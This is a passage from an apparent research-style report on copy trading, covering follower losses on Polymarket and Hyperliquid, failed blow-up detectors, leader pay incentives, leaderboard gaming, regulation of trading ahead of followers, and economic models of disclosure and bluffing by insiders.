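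A follower may also get a worse price than the leader when the leader has not moved the price. Akey and colleagues found that successful Polymarket traders tend to post an offer at their own price and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful traders accept the offers of others. In *Whether Is Not When*, accounts with significant profits from timing had posted the order in 62 percent of their trading by value, compared with 36 percent for other accounts. Suppose the highest offer to buy is 40 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 42. A leader who offers 40 cents and waits may get shares at that price, but a follower who wants to buy immediately has to pay 42. A program that immediately copies each completed trade therefore loses the part of the leader's profit that comes from waiting.

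Speed matters even more on Hyperliquid. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) ranked 2,314 wallets by how far prices moved in their favour in the ten seconds after they traded. The ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.52 from one ten-day period to the next, whereas Barton and colleagues found almost no correlation between AI agents' profit ranks in consecutive periods. But prices moved only 0.0211 percent in favour of the top tenth of wallets after ten seconds, or $2.11 on a $10,000 trade, and more than half of that came within the first half-second. A follower that took even one second to react would have missed most of the gain, and fees could easily cancel out the rest.

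### Looking for warning signs before a collapse

A follower loses a little on each trade by buying or selling later than the leader, but can lose nearly everything if the leader's account collapses. Companies that offer copy trading often sell risk scores and automatic stops on the assumption that a leader's behaviour changes before its account collapses. Peng tested this assumption on Hyperliquid's public leaderboard.

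Peng started with 37,895 addresses, kept the 10,395 whose accounts had been worth at least $25,000 at some point before 1 June 2025, and followed them until the end of April 2026. The selection used only data from before June 2025, so accounts that later collapsed stayed in the sample. A study of only today's successful accounts would miss them and make leaders look safer than they are.

Peng counted an account as blown up if it fell more than 70 percent from its peak, did not recover to 80 percent of that peak within 30 days, and at least half of the fall came from trading losses. The last condition matters because leaders also withdraw money, and withdrawals accounted for 65 percent of the falls that met the first two conditions. If a leader with $100,000 withdraws $70,000 and loses $10,000, the account is down 80 percent, but trading caused an eighth of the fall. Peng would not count this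 as a blow-up and would keep tracking the account with $20,000 as its new peak.

Peng left out three days on which the whole market fell. The remaining 2,621 blow-ups, about a quarter of the accounts in the sample, happened on only 48 dates, so Peng calculated margins of error by treating the dates, rather than the accounts, as the independent observations.

For 2,477 of these accounts, there was enough trading history to compare two dates. One was when the account first fell 10 percent below its peak. The other was when its behaviour first clearly got worse compared with its own early record. Any of three changes counted:

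- its leverage (the size of its positions relative to its own money) rose to more than 1.5 times its earlier high level, meaning the level it had exceeded only a tenth of the time
- its leverage passed that earlier high level while it was adding to a losing position
- it attached stop-loss orders to its trades much less often

The leader's behaviour changed before the losses began in only 216 cases, or about 9 percent. In 1,706 cases, or 69 percent, it showed no gradual change. These leaders may have made one huge trade, been caught by a sudden price move, or taken large risks from the start. In most of the remaining cases, behaviour changed only after the losses had begun. In cases with dates for both, the median change in behaviour came eight days after the losses began.

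All but one of the 216 early warnings came from rising leverage. The warnings were often useful, since half came at least 13 days before the account had fallen 10 percent. But a follower could not have known in advance which leaders would give a warning.

### A detector that did no better than chance

To try to catch what these simple rules miss, Peng built a detector that looks at three kinds of behaviour together: how much risk the leader takes, whether it still uses safeguards such as stop-losses, and whether it shows signs of emotional trading, such as adding money to a losing position. Every four hours, the detector compares the leader's behaviour with the leader's own early record. It gives an alarm only if the evidence stays strong for three periods in a row. Peng counted an alarm as early only if it came before the account had fallen 30 percent and before the exchange had forcibly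 closed any position.

Peng chose the detector's settings on one group of accounts, then tested it once, with those settings unchanged, on a separate group of 990 accounts that blew up and 404 that stayed stable. Peng put three simpler alarms through the same test.

| Alarm | Blow-ups flagged early | Stable accounts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's detector | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| High leverage for that account | 10.5% | 7.4% |
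| Losses speeding up | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Leverage rising while adding to a losing position | 15.3% | 17.1% |

The detector flagged a smaller share of the accounts that blew up than of those that didn't. Its AUC was 0.49, so it ranked accounts no better than guessing. The leverage alarm did slightly better but still wasn't much use. If a quarter of leaders blow up, as in Peng's sample, a leader that sets off this alarm has about a 32 percent chance of blowing up.

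Peng found that an earlier version of the project, which had seemed to produce a usable detector, had counted withdrawals as blow-ups. Correcting this error made the result disappear.

These tests all measure change from the leader's own past behaviour, so a leader that was reckless from the start looks normal. Followers might do better by avoiding leaders that always use high leverage, but Peng did not test this. The leverage figures were also rough estimates from public orders, and better data might reveal more. These results still don't support relying on a behavioural alarm instead of a limit on losses.

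### What a loss limit can and cannot prevent

Followers can use a loss limit without knowing why leaders fail. In roughly 91 percent of Peng's cases, a rule triggered by a 10 percent fall in the leader's account would have acted at least as early as one triggered by worse behaviour, usually because the leader's behaviour never changed. Peng therefore recommends the loss limit, which is the simpler rule.

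This argument is only about timing. Peng did not run the test in the table on a plain loss limit, so it is unclear how often one would stop followers from copying a leader who was about to recover. Accounts that use a lot of leverage often fall 10 percent, so a limit set that low might eventually end the copying of most leaders.

A loss limit still lets an owner lose up to that limit with each leader. An owner who sets it at 20 percent and moves to a new leader each time it is reached can lose 49 percent with three leaders. The limit works less well when prices jump. With ten times leverage, a 2 percent fall in price costs 20 percent of the stake and should trigger the limit, but if the price drops 8 percent before anyone can trade, the follower loses 80 percent. On Polymarket, a share can go from 40 cents to nothing as soon as a result is known. If many followers have the same limit, they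 will all try to sell at once and push the price down further.

Software should apply the limit to the follower's own account. A withdrawal would often trigger a limit on the leader's balance, and such a limit would not protect followers from a leader who profits at their expense, because that leader's balance would be rising. In the worked example near the beginning, followers lost about 4 percent each time the leader exploited them, so a 20 percent limit on their own accounts would stop the copying only after the sixth round.

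### Whether any leader misled its followers on purpose

Neither study was designed to detect exploitation. Jia and Sun made $1 purchases, which were too small to move prices or be worth exploiting, and did not examine how leaders behaved when larger sums followed them. Peng recorded each account's losses but not the reasons for them. A leader may gamble out of overconfidence, or because a platform rewards it for attracting followers, without trying to take money from them.

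*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several Polymarket wallets and that several people may share one. The owner of a wallet that appears to have lost money may therefore have made more with another.

Sethi, in *Guessing Games*, explains how a trader could exploit people who copy bets. Many people look for new Polymarket accounts that place large, confident bets on a single event, because the owner may have inside information. A trader without inside information could open a new account and place a large bet so that others copy it and push up the price. The trader would then bet the other way from a second, hidden wallet, which would gain more than the first might lose.

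Sethi gives a possible example. On 14 January 2026, someone opened an account and spent over $40,000 on about 250,000 shares that would pay out if the United States struck Iran that day. The shares cost an average of 15.6 cents each. While the account was buying, traders exchanged more than 5.58 million shares, and the price rose as high as 55 cents. The strike did not happen, and the shares became worthless.

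The trader could have used a second wallet to guarantee a profit whether or not the attack happened. Suppose the second wallet bought "no" shares at about 60 cents each, when the price of a "yes" share had reached 40 cents. With the first wallet's "yes" shares, bought at 15.6 cents, each pair would have cost 75.6 cents and been certain to pay out $1. On 250,000 pairs, the trader would have made $61,000 before fees. The profit would have come from people who bought "yes" shares at 40 cents, some of them perhaps because they had noticed the first wallet.

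Nobody has shown that the second wallet existed. Sethi thinks it quite likely that the trader had heard about a real plan to attack but not that it had been postponed. The price could also have risen because of news or rumours.

There is better evidence that wealthy traders copy this type of bet. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*, reports that a suspected insider bet on American military action against Iran hours before the strikes of June 2025. A bot then placed a similar bet of $200,000, and a large trader placed one of $100,000. Chepkova also reports that prosecutors charged an American soldier in April 2026 with using classified information to bet on events in Venezuela, allegedly for a profit of about $409,881. If some suspicious accounts belong to insiders, copying them can be reasonable, which makes a convincing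 imitation of an insider more valuable.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that suspected insiders earned an average return of 132 percent, while large traders lost an average of 2 percent and bots lost 1 percent. These group averages do not isolate the copied bets, so they do not show that copying lost money. Accounts counted as suspected insiders only if they won at least 75 percent of their long shots, so the search would have missed an account that lost its visible bets on purpose, which is the kind of deception that Sethi describes.

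To prove such a case, an investigator would have to link the two wallets. The Collective tried to trace the owners of suspicious wallets but often could not trace the money past services that pool many users' funds. Polymarket's international site does not require customers to identify themselves, so the Collective wants law-enforcement agencies to use their power to demand records.

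## Retail copy-trading platforms, their leaderboards and their rules

Most retail copy-trading platforms pay leaders for attracting followers. A leader who expects the payments to continue has a reason to be honest, because exploited followers may leave. The strength of that reason depends on what the platform pays for, how it ranks leaders, and how easily a leader can replace followers who leave.

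### What platforms pay leaders for

The terms below come from Guan and from *Stranger Danger?* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2024), a study of the cryptocurrency platforms Bybit and TraderWagon. TraderWagon announced that its service would move to the exchange Binance in late 2023.

| Platform | What a leader receives | What raises the leader's pay |
|---|---|---|
| ZuluTrade | $5 for every $100,000 that followers trade | More trading |
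| eToro, outside the US | Up to 1.5% a year of the money copying the leader | More followers' money |
| Bybit | 10–15% of followers' profits | Bigger gains |
| TraderWagon | 10% of followers' profits, plus 10% of their trading fees in profitable weeks | Bigger gains and more trading |
| Autopilot | The leader's own subscription fee | More subscribers |

ZuluTrade pays leaders for how much their followers trade, whether or not the trades are profitable. If followers have $23,000 between them, they must trade $460,000, or 20 times that amount, for the leader to earn $23. On eToro, a leader with the same followers could earn up to $345 a year, even if the followers lost money.

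Leaders who take a share of their followers' profits generally don't share the losses, so they can earn more by taking bigger risks. Suppose followers have $10,000 and the leader takes 10 percent of their gains. A safe trade that earns 1 percent pays the leader $10. A coin flip that gains or loses 20 percent pays the leader $200 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $100. The followers lose $100 on average, because they pay the leader's fee on gains but bear all of their losses. Only the leader's own stake discourages the gamble, and it can be tiny.

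Few leaders earn much under any of these schemes. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) counted followers on four platforms. On eToro, only 1.25 percent of 193,701 ranked users had followers, and the top 5 percent of users with followers accounted for 92.8 percent of all copying relationships. A trader outside this group has almost no fee income to lose, and one lucky gamble could move them up the ranking.

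### How the default ranking directs followers

Kawai and colleagues collected data from TraderWagon and Bybit between October 2022 and August 2023. TraderWagon's default leaderboard ranked portfolios by percentage return, initially over 30 days. Bybit's ranked them by the total profit of all their copiers over the past seven days. The average copier entrusted a leader with $1,000 to $2,000 on TraderWagon and about $500 on Bybit.

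The researchers used the share of a portfolio's copier places that were filled as its popularity, then compared this with its rank under several measures. First place has the lowest number, so a correlation of −1 would mean that popularity matched rank perfectly. The TraderWagon figures predate a redesign in March 2023.

| Ranked by | TraderWagon | Bybit |
|---|---|---|
| Return over 30 days | −0.53 (default) | −0.25 |
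| Copiers' total profit over 7 days | Not shown to users | −0.65 (default) |
| Leader's profit since opening the portfolio | −0.20 | −0.57 |

On each platform, popularity followed the default ranking most closely. Bybit's figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a portfolio with more copiers tends to have a larger total copier profit, so popularity may raise a portfolio's rank as well as result from it.

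TraderWagon offers a better test because its ranking did not depend on the number of copiers. Kawai and colleagues estimated the effect of appearing on the leaderboard's first page, controlling for a portfolio's return, age and total profit. At the median, appearing there was associated with an increase in the share of copier slots filled of 22 percentage points before the redesign and 13 points after it. An extra 100 percentage points of return was associated with an increase of at most 5 points. For a portfolio with room for 200 copiers, 22 points is about 45 more copiers.

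TraderWagon did not choose the first page at random, so something else about those portfolios may explain part of the difference. But the finding fits Barton and colleagues' evidence that AI trading agents favoured assets on a displayed list.

After reaching the first page of the leaderboard, leaders made between half and three-quarters of their total profit from copiers' fees, so they had a strong reason to get there by any means. Doing so takes little money when the ranking uses percentage returns, because turning $1 into $2 is a 100 percent return.

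A leader can build a winning record at even less cost by running several accounts. TraderWagon let each leader publish six portfolios, and ZuluTrade allows ten accounts. For example, a leader could open eight accounts and have four bet on the first day that bitcoin will rise and four that it will fall. The four winning accounts split the same way on the second day, and the two that win again split on the third. One account then has three wins out of three, whichever way bitcoin moved. Across the eight accounts, the gains and losses cancel apart from fees, and the leader can close the accounts that lost.

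Bybit ranks leaders by their copiers' profit in dollars, so a leader can also raise its rank by copying its own portfolios, though counting dollars means this takes more money. Bybit forbids leaders to run several portfolios as a hedge, but Kawai and colleagues found it unclear how far Bybit enforces the rule. They also show the history of one TraderWagon leader whose fourth portfolio reached the front page in February 2023. The leader closed most of its later portfolios quickly and at a loss. The leader may have been gaming the ranking, or trying out strategies and keeping those that worked.

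Bybit's promotions add to the danger for followers. Bybit allows a new leader up to 100 copiers and a leader at the highest level, Gold, up to 2,000. Copiers typically made money in the first week or so after a leader's promotion to Gold, but their profits then fell sharply and turned negative. In the worst quarter of cases, a portfolio's copiers were together down more than $15,000 within ten days. This is probably because Bybit promotes leaders after a good run that is partly luck, then opens their portfolios to many more people just as the luck runs out.

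### What a ranking and a copy button do to risk-taking

Apesteguia and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether seeing and copying successful traders makes people take more risk. In 2017 they recruited 176 students in Heidelberg and paid them according to one of their decisions. Each participant picked one of four assets, all priced at 100, and could sell it at any time over 40 periods:

- **A** stayed at 100.
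- **B** rose 5 percent or fell 4 percent each period, with equal chances.
- **C** rose 5.5 percent or fell 3 percent, but had a 1 percent chance each period of crashing to 50 and staying there.
- **D** rose 10 percent or fell 3 percent, but had a 4 percent chance each period of the same crash.

D is a poor bet for most people. It has only about a 20 percent chance of getting through 40 periods without a crash, and someone who held it throughout would finish with 118 on average, compared with 122 for B and 127 for C. But the few who hold D and avoid a crash can finish far ahead of everyone else, so they tend to top a ranking by profit.

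Everyone knew these odds and could run simulations of each asset before choosing. They then played two rounds. Before the second, 80 people received no new information. Another 48 saw a list of what those 80 had chosen and earned in round one, with the highest earners at the top. The last 48 saw the same list with a copy button beside each entry. Pressing it gave them whatever that person had earned in round two, which they could not yet see.

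The table combines the paper's results with counts from the *Online Appendix to "Copy trading"* (2019). Copiers count as choosing D if the person they copied chose D in round one.

| Group | Chose D in round one | Chose D in round two |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 15% | 33% |
| Ranked list | 23% | 48% |
| Ranked list and copy button | 31% | 65% |

Of the 48 people who had a copy button, 17 copied someone. Twelve of those 17 picked the top earner, and 15 picked someone who had held D. Before the trading rounds, everyone had chosen between lotteries of varying risk, and those who chose more cautiously were more likely to copy. This link was only weakly significant once the researchers controlled for other differences.

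The button's effect is smaller than the last column suggests. In round one, when all three groups faced the same task, the group that later got the button already chose D more often. Every group also took more risk in round two. The share choosing D rose by 18 percentage points with no information, 25 with the list, and 33 with the list and button. This suggests the list and button together added about 16 points and the button itself about 8, though groups of 48 are too small to measure such differences precisely.

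The group with the copy button also made the most money, but by luck. Twelve people copied the top earner because of past results, expecting the same kind of gamble. In round two the top earner switched to the moderate asset B instead, and did well. IOSCO lists unannounced changes of strategy like this one among the risks of copy trading.

The published version of *Copy Trading* (2020) concludes that copy trading leads to excessive risk-taking. IOSCO reports that researchers at Strasbourg University, working for the French securities regulator, also linked copy trading to riskier behaviour. The leaders in the Heidelberg experiment earned nothing from being copied and had no way to exploit anyone. On a real platform, leaders compete for fees, so the top of the ranking may contain even more gamblers.

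### When future fees deter exploitation

Suppose a leader's followers hold $23,000, the sum they spent in the worked example near the beginning. They earn 1 percent a period, or $230, and pay the leader 10 percent of their gains, so an honest leader earns $23 a period. Exploiting the followers once would earn the leader $1,000, but they would then all leave, so the leader has to weigh that immediate gain against the future fees it would lose.

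A dollar that arrives next period is worth δ dollars today, where δ, the discount factor, is less than 1. A dollar two periods away is worth δ², and so on. This gives:

**value of later fees = 23 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 23 × δ / (1 − δ)**

With a discount factor of 0.99, the later fees are worth $2,277, which makes honesty more profitable than exploitation. At 0.95 they are worth only $437, and exploitation is more profitable. The two strategies are equally profitable at a discount factor of just under 0.978.

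The leader's discount factor depends on its patience and on how likely its followers are to leave whatever it does. If that chance is 5 percent each period, the factor is 0.95 at most. On TraderWagon, portfolios typically lasted 2.9 days, and the average was 16.1 days. If a portfolio had the same chance of closing every day, that average would mean a factor of about 0.94. Later fees would then be worth about $347, even if followers earned 1 percent every day.

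Larger trades weaken the deterrent. If the leader in the worked example bought three times as many shares, and followers still bought four shares for each of the leader's, the leader would gain $9,000 by exploiting them. The followers would have spent $87,000, so the leader would earn $87 a period in fees by trading honestly. At a discount factor of 0.99, those later fees would be worth $8,613, which is too little to deter the leader.

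The calculation also assumes that the leader can keep earning 1 percent for its followers. A leader that knows it reached the top by luck can expect much less from honest trading, so a ranking that promotes lucky accounts is promoting those with the least to lose by cheating.

Followers may not notice a loss of 4 percent. Even at a factor of 0.99, exploiting them once is profitable for the leader if the chance of losing them is below 44 percent.

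### New accounts and short memories

A leader that loses its followers can sometimes start again under another name. If a new account could attract the same money after ten periods, the leader would give up only about $218 in fees at a factor of 0.99. Honesty would pay better only if rebuilding took at least 58 periods. Platforms vary in how hard they make it to start again. eToro requires leaders to show their full name and picture and to have traded there for at least two months, while ZuluTrade lets anyone become a leader and identifies most leaders only by a username.

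Running several accounts has a similar effect, because a leader can exploit the followers of one account without risking the fees from the others, as long as nobody connects them. When Kawai and colleagues studied Bybit's public data, it did not show which portfolios belonged to the same person.

Rankings that cover only recent weeks help a leader recover from ordinary losses. A bad month drops out of a 30-day ranking after another month. Exploitation may not show up in such a ranking at all, because it raises the leader's own return. Bybit's default ranking would show the followers' losses, but only for seven days and only if the leader had not hidden them by copying its own trades.

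A platform could strengthen the deterrent by linking each person's accounts and holding a deposit that a leader would forfeit for exploiting followers. At a factor of 0.95, future fees fall $563 short of the $1,000 gain, so a deposit slightly above $563 would make honesty more profitable than exploitation, provided the platform always caught the leader. Platforms have little immediate reason to do this because, as Kawai and colleagues point out, they earn commissions on trading whoever wins or loses.

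### Who is responsible for a copied trade

In May 2025 IOSCO set out five good practices for firms that offer copy trading. These firms should:

- check whether their service counts as investment advice, portfolio management or another activity that needs a licence
- monitor their own marketing and that of their leaders, including what they disclose about leaders' pay
- set procedures for choosing and removing leaders, taking account of their competence and any complaints
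- regularly review leaders' conduct and followers' results
- assess conflicts of interest, including those that leaders' pay creates.

The practices are guidance, so they bind nobody until a national regulator adopts them. None of the five mentions trading ahead of followers, but a reviewer applying the fourth could detect it by comparing both sides of the same trades and finding that the leader kept making money while its followers lost it. IOSCO recognises that followers' orders can move the price against some followers. It also warns that a burst of near-identical trades makes it harder to identify the person behind a manipulation.

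In the European Union, the regulation of copy trading depends mainly on whether the customer has to act before each trade. Under guidance from 2012, a firm that automatically carries out trades on someone else's signals is managing the customer's portfolio and needs permission to do so. If the customer must approve each trade, the firm may be giving advice or passing on orders instead. Britain's FCA takes the same view of automatic copying.

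EU rules put most of the duties on the firm that places the orders. A 2023 briefing from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, covers whether copying suits the customer, how firms pay leaders and what qualifications leaders have. Leaders who make recommendations or present themselves as experts also come under EU market abuse rules.

Responsibility is less clearly divided when followers run the copying software themselves. The Dutch regulator has identified such an arrangement, in which a program on the investor's own computer turns a leader's signals into orders for a broker. An AI agent that copies a leader for its owner works much the same way, and the broker may see only an order from its customer.

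Japan regulates leaders more directly, requiring them to register if they contract to provide investment advice for pay. Japan's regulator thinks this requirement is probably why copy trading is so rare there. Only one company offered it when IOSCO did its survey, and that company didn't pay its leaders.

### Trading ahead of followers in American law

The leading American case on trading ahead of one's own recommendations is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. The firm published an investment newsletter. On six occasions in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them to subscribers as long-term investments, then sold at a profit when the price rose. It did not tell subscribers about these trades. The Court held that such secrecy was a fraud on clients under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission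 (SEC) did not have to prove that the firm meant to harm its clients or that they lost money.

The newsletter case only partly fits a copy-trading leader. Followers know that the leader buys first, because copying works that way, but they don't know whether it bought in order to sell to them or traded even earlier from another account. The remedy in that case was disclosure, but software that copies automatically would not respond to a warning unless its owner had set it to check for one.

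The Act also applies only to advisers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover publishers of genuine newsletters that give all their readers the same impersonal advice. A leader could argue that it is also a publisher because it only publishes its trades, but its copiers, unlike newsletter readers, don't decide for themselves whether to buy.

Recent cases against social-media promoters involve similar trading. In December 2022 the SEC charged eight people with large followings on Twitter and the chat service Discord, alleging that they made about $100 million by promoting shares and secretly selling them. In one example Guan recounts from the related criminal indictment, a defendant announced buying 100,000 shares of Torchlight Energy at $4.22 on 16 February 2021 and, a minute later, predicted a price above $10. The defendant allegedly began selling within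 seconds and sold everything in less than half an hour, for a profit of about $22,800. A federal court in Texas dismissed the criminal case in March 2024, and prosecutors appealed. Guan described the case as still in litigation in September 2026.

These promoters allegedly lied to make people buy, but a copy-trading leader can get followers to buy without saying anything. Guan argues that this could make fraud hard to prove, since private fraud claims usually depend on a false or misleading statement. But the SEC's main anti-fraud rule also covers deceptive schemes and practices, which might include a purchase made only to set off other people's orders. A separate law forbids manipulating share prices, but prosecutors or the SEC would have to show why the leader traded, and Guan notes that intent can be very difficult to prove.

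### Arguments over heavier regulation

Guan calls leaders who escape a portfolio manager's duties "shadow intermediaries". The usual defence is that followers keep their money in their own brokerage accounts. Guan considers this a technicality, and some platforms' advertising supports that view. Collective2, for example, tells prospective leaders that they can run their own hedge fund without the legal hassle of starting one. Guan proposes regulating leaders and platforms as investment advisers or money managers, or at least as brokers, who must act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment.

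Some copy-trading platforms already file with the SEC as investment advisers. One is Autopilot, which lets people copy the trades of politicians and hedge-fund managers and reported more than $450 million under management in February 2026.

There are good arguments against much stricter rules. Copy trading can be cheap, and customers whose money stays in their own accounts run less risk of a manager stealing it. Guan accepts that a well-run version with safeguards could be better than an actively managed fund, though copying as it works now compares badly with a low-cost index fund. Regulators told IOSCO that copying could also bring more people into investing and teach them about it.

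Registering every leader would be expensive for the amounts involved. Kawai and colleagues found that the average leader with followers managed about $10,000 of other people's money. At eToro's top rate of 1.5 percent, that would earn the leader $150 a year, which would hardly pay for legal advice. Japan's experience suggests that most small leaders would probably stop, leaving followers with fewer honest leaders as well as fewer dishonest ones.

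Registration would also miss some of the people whom others copy. Politicians and hedge-fund managers usually haven't agreed to be copied, so it would be odd to give them duties towards followers they don't know about. Programs like Jia and Sun's can copy any wallet on a public blockchain without a platform's help. If rules made regulated platforms too expensive or inconvenient, some followers would move to such programs and lose protections such as eToro's single price for leaders and followers.

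It makes more sense to put the main duties on platforms, as the EU does, than on each leader. A platform has records of both sides of every copied trade and can check which of its accounts belong to the same customer. It cannot see accounts that the leader holds at other firms, so catching a leader who uses one to trade ahead would take a regulator that can demand those firms' records.

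## Investors whose trades are published by law

American law makes large investors publish what they own, so services such as Autopilot can copy hedge-fund managers who never agreed to it. Company directors and officers must also report their trades in their own company's shares. These investors are leaders whether or not they want followers, and economists have studied for decades how they might respond.

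### What investors must report, and when

Congress created the quarterly holdings report, Form 13F, in 1975. A manager with at least $100 million in the stocks the form covers must file within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The law firm HSF Kramer (2020) notes that the threshold originally applied to about 300 managers, who held roughly 75 percent of institutional shareholdings by value. By 2020 it applied to 5,089 managers, and the SEC proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion. It was still $100 million in September 2025, when the SEC asked to keep using the form, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025).

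Company insiders must report a trade within two business days. Until August 2002, the deadline was the tenth day of the following month, so a trade on 1 March could stay private until 10 April.

Mutual funds and similar registered funds file a separate monthly report, Form N-PORT. InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes extended Form N-PORT deadlines and return to quarterly reporting* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC proposed giving them 15 more days to file it. The proposal would also reverse a 2024 decision to publish funds' holdings more often than quarterly. Followers of these funds would then see holdings less often and after a longer delay.

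### Why an informed trader adds random trades

Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, worked out how an insider should trade if it must publish each trade before making the next. In the two-round version of their model, one insider knows a share's true value. Other investors buy and sell at random. Market makers, the firms that quote prices, see only the total of everyone's orders. After the first round, the insider publishes its order.

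Suppose the insider simply bought more shares the better its news was. Market makers could then work back from the published order to the exact value of the share, and would trade any amount at that price. But an insider who knew this could publish a misleading order and then trade without limit at the wrong price. This rules out any equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by changing) in which the order reveals the news exactly. The insider instead adds a random number of shares, z, which may be negative:

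**first order = β₁ × (true value − starting price) + z**

*Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) gives the equilibrium for any number of insiders, which matches the original result when there is one insider. In the table, σᵥ is the standard deviation of the share's value, or roughly how far the value tends to be from the starting price, and σᵤ is the standard deviation of other investors' total order in each round. The example uses a starting price of $100, a σᵥ of $10 and a σᵤ of 1,000 shares.

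| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought in round one per $1 of underpricing (β₁) | σᵤ / (√2 σᵥ) | 71 |
| Standard deviation of the random part (z) | σᵤ / √2 | 707 shares |
| Price impact per share, both rounds (λ) | σᵥ / (2√2 σᵤ) | $0.0035 |
| Change in the market's estimate per published share (γ) | σᵥ / (√2 σᵤ) | $0.0071 |
| Shares bought in round two per $1 of underpricing (β₂) | √2 σᵤ / σᵥ | 141 |

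Half of the variance in the first order comes from the insider's information and half from the random part. Someone who saw a purchase of 707 shares and didn't know about the random part would conclude that the share was worth $110. Market makers know about the random part, so they raise their estimate only to $105.

The random part costs the insider nothing on average. If D is the gap between the true value and the starting price, and x is the first order, the insider's expected profit over both rounds is:

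**x(D − λx) + (D − γx)² / 4λ**

The first term is the profit from round one. The second is the most the insider can make in round two, once the market has reacted to the published order. In equilibrium γ is twice λ, so every term containing x cancels and the profit is D²/4λ whatever the first order was. The next table shows this for an insider who knows the share is worth $110.

| First order | Profit in round one | Market's estimate after publication | Second order | Profit in round two | Total |
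|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,414 | $7,071 | $110 | None | $0 | $7,071 |
| Buys 707 | $5,303 | $105 | Buys 707 | $1,768 | $7,071 |
| None | $0 | $100 | Buys 1,414 | $7,071 | $7,071 |
| Sells 707 | −$8,839 | $95 | Buys 2,121 | $15,910 | $7,071 |

In the last row, the insider sells a share that it knows is too cheap. A quarter of the time, the random part of the first order outweighs the information and the order goes the wrong way. Huddart and colleagues call the practice dissimulation and distinguish it from manipulation. The insider is hiding what it knows and has no reason to prefer a misleading order to an honest one.

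More frequent reports make each one less informative. *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (Kim and Choi, 2026) gives formulas for any number of trading rounds. With 100 rounds and full competition among market makers, 99 percent of the variance in the first order is random. That order is in the wrong direction about 47 percent of the time, so a program that copied it would do little better than chance. The whole series of orders still reveals the truth in the end.

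### What disclosure does to profits and prices

In the two-round example, an insider who could keep its trades secret would expect to make about $8,780, so disclosure cuts its profit by roughly a fifth. Other investors gain what the insider loses. Prices also become more accurate, because the first round removes half of the market's uncertainty about the share's value, measured by variance, compared with 31 percent when trades are secret. Market makers have less to fear from the insider, so an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by $3.54. With secret trades, it would move the price by $4.62 in the first round and $4.16 in the second. With many rounds, disclosure halves both the insider's profit and the price impact.

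Competition between insiders speeds this up. In Gong and Liu's model, 10 percent of the uncertainty is left after the first round if two insiders know the same thing, compared with 50 percent if there is only one insider. A follower should therefore learn more from two informed leaders who compete than from one who trades alone.

To test the theory, Kim and Choi compared 4,046 American stocks before and after the reporting deadline for insiders changed in August 2002. They looked at the spread, the gap between the prices at which market makers buy and sell, which tends to be wider when informed traders are a bigger threat. Spreads fell more for stocks with fewer market makers, as their model predicts. But the average spread was 2.50 percent before and after the change. The test is therefore better evidence of which stocks gained most from faster disclosure than of how much the market gained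 overall.

### Trading the wrong way on purpose

In John and Narayanan's 1997 model, an insider can have a positive reason to trade the wrong way. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by ‘Small’ Traders* sets out the main conditions. The share has two possible values, and the insider can trade only a fixed quantity in each round and must publish the first trade before making the second. Wrong-way trading can then be an equilibrium if one value is more likely than the other.

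A simplified example shows why the odds matter. Suppose a share has a 70 percent chance of being worth $110 and a 30 percent chance of being worth $90, so its price is $104. The insider knows the share is worth $110 and can trade 100 shares a round. If the insider buys, it makes $6 a share, and its report raises the price to $110, leaving nothing more to gain. If it sells instead and the market believes the report, the price falls to $90, and the insider buys the shares back, making $14 each.

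An insider with the less likely, bad news does better by trading honestly. It makes $14 a share by selling, but only $6 by buying at $104 and then selling at $110. If good and bad news were equally likely, the price would be $100 and either approach would make $10. Deception is therefore more profitable than honest trading when the insider's news is what the market already thought likely, because an honest trade then earns little.

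Market makers would not keep believing such reports. Once they expect some insiders with good news to sell, a reported sale moves the price less, and the deception becomes less profitable.

American law also has a direct remedy, the short-swing rule, which makes a company's officers and directors give up any profit from reversing a trade within six months. The rule takes away the insider's $14 a share. It would also take away the leader's profit in the worked example near the beginning, where the leader bought and soon sold to its followers. Gelsomini finds that the rule prevents wrong-way trades in a model of small traders too, but that it can also deter honest trades that would have made prices more accurate. The EU's directives contain no such rule, and the American rule does not cover a trader whose only connection with a company is that other people copy its trades in the company's shares.

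Followers can give a leader a reason to trade against its own information. *Microstructure Bluffing with Nested Information* (Chakraborty and Yılmaz, 2007) models followers who know whether a leader has private information but not whether the news is good or bad. If the leader always traded honestly, the followers would all copy it in the second round and push the price to the share's true value, leaving the leader no further profit. A leader with good news could do better by selling first, letting the followers sell too, and then buying from them at a lower price. Chakraborty and Yılmaz prove that, with enough followers, the leader sometimes bluffs like this in every equilibrium. Without followers, some bluffing is guaranteed only if the market already thinks the leader very probably has information.

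These followers are rational and free not to trade, so they would not keep copying a leader if they expected to lose money by doing so. They take the leader's possible bluffs into account and act on its trades only when the odds are good enough.

### A guru whose lies look like mistakes

Concern for its reputation may not stop a leader from lying, even if it wants followers to believe it again. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) model insiders and gurus who make announcements about an asset they can also trade. Because their private information is imperfect, even an honest guru is sometimes wrong, so a dishonest one can mislead the market repeatedly without the public ever being sure that he is dishonest.

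Suppose an honest guru's calls are right 80 percent of the time, and investors think a particular guru is 90 percent likely to be honest. A dishonest guru has equally good information but reverses half of its calls, so it is wrong half the time. After one wrong call, investors should still think the guru is 78 percent likely to be honest. If the next call is right, that probability rises to 85 percent. If honest gurus were never wrong, a single wrong call would prove the guru dishonest.

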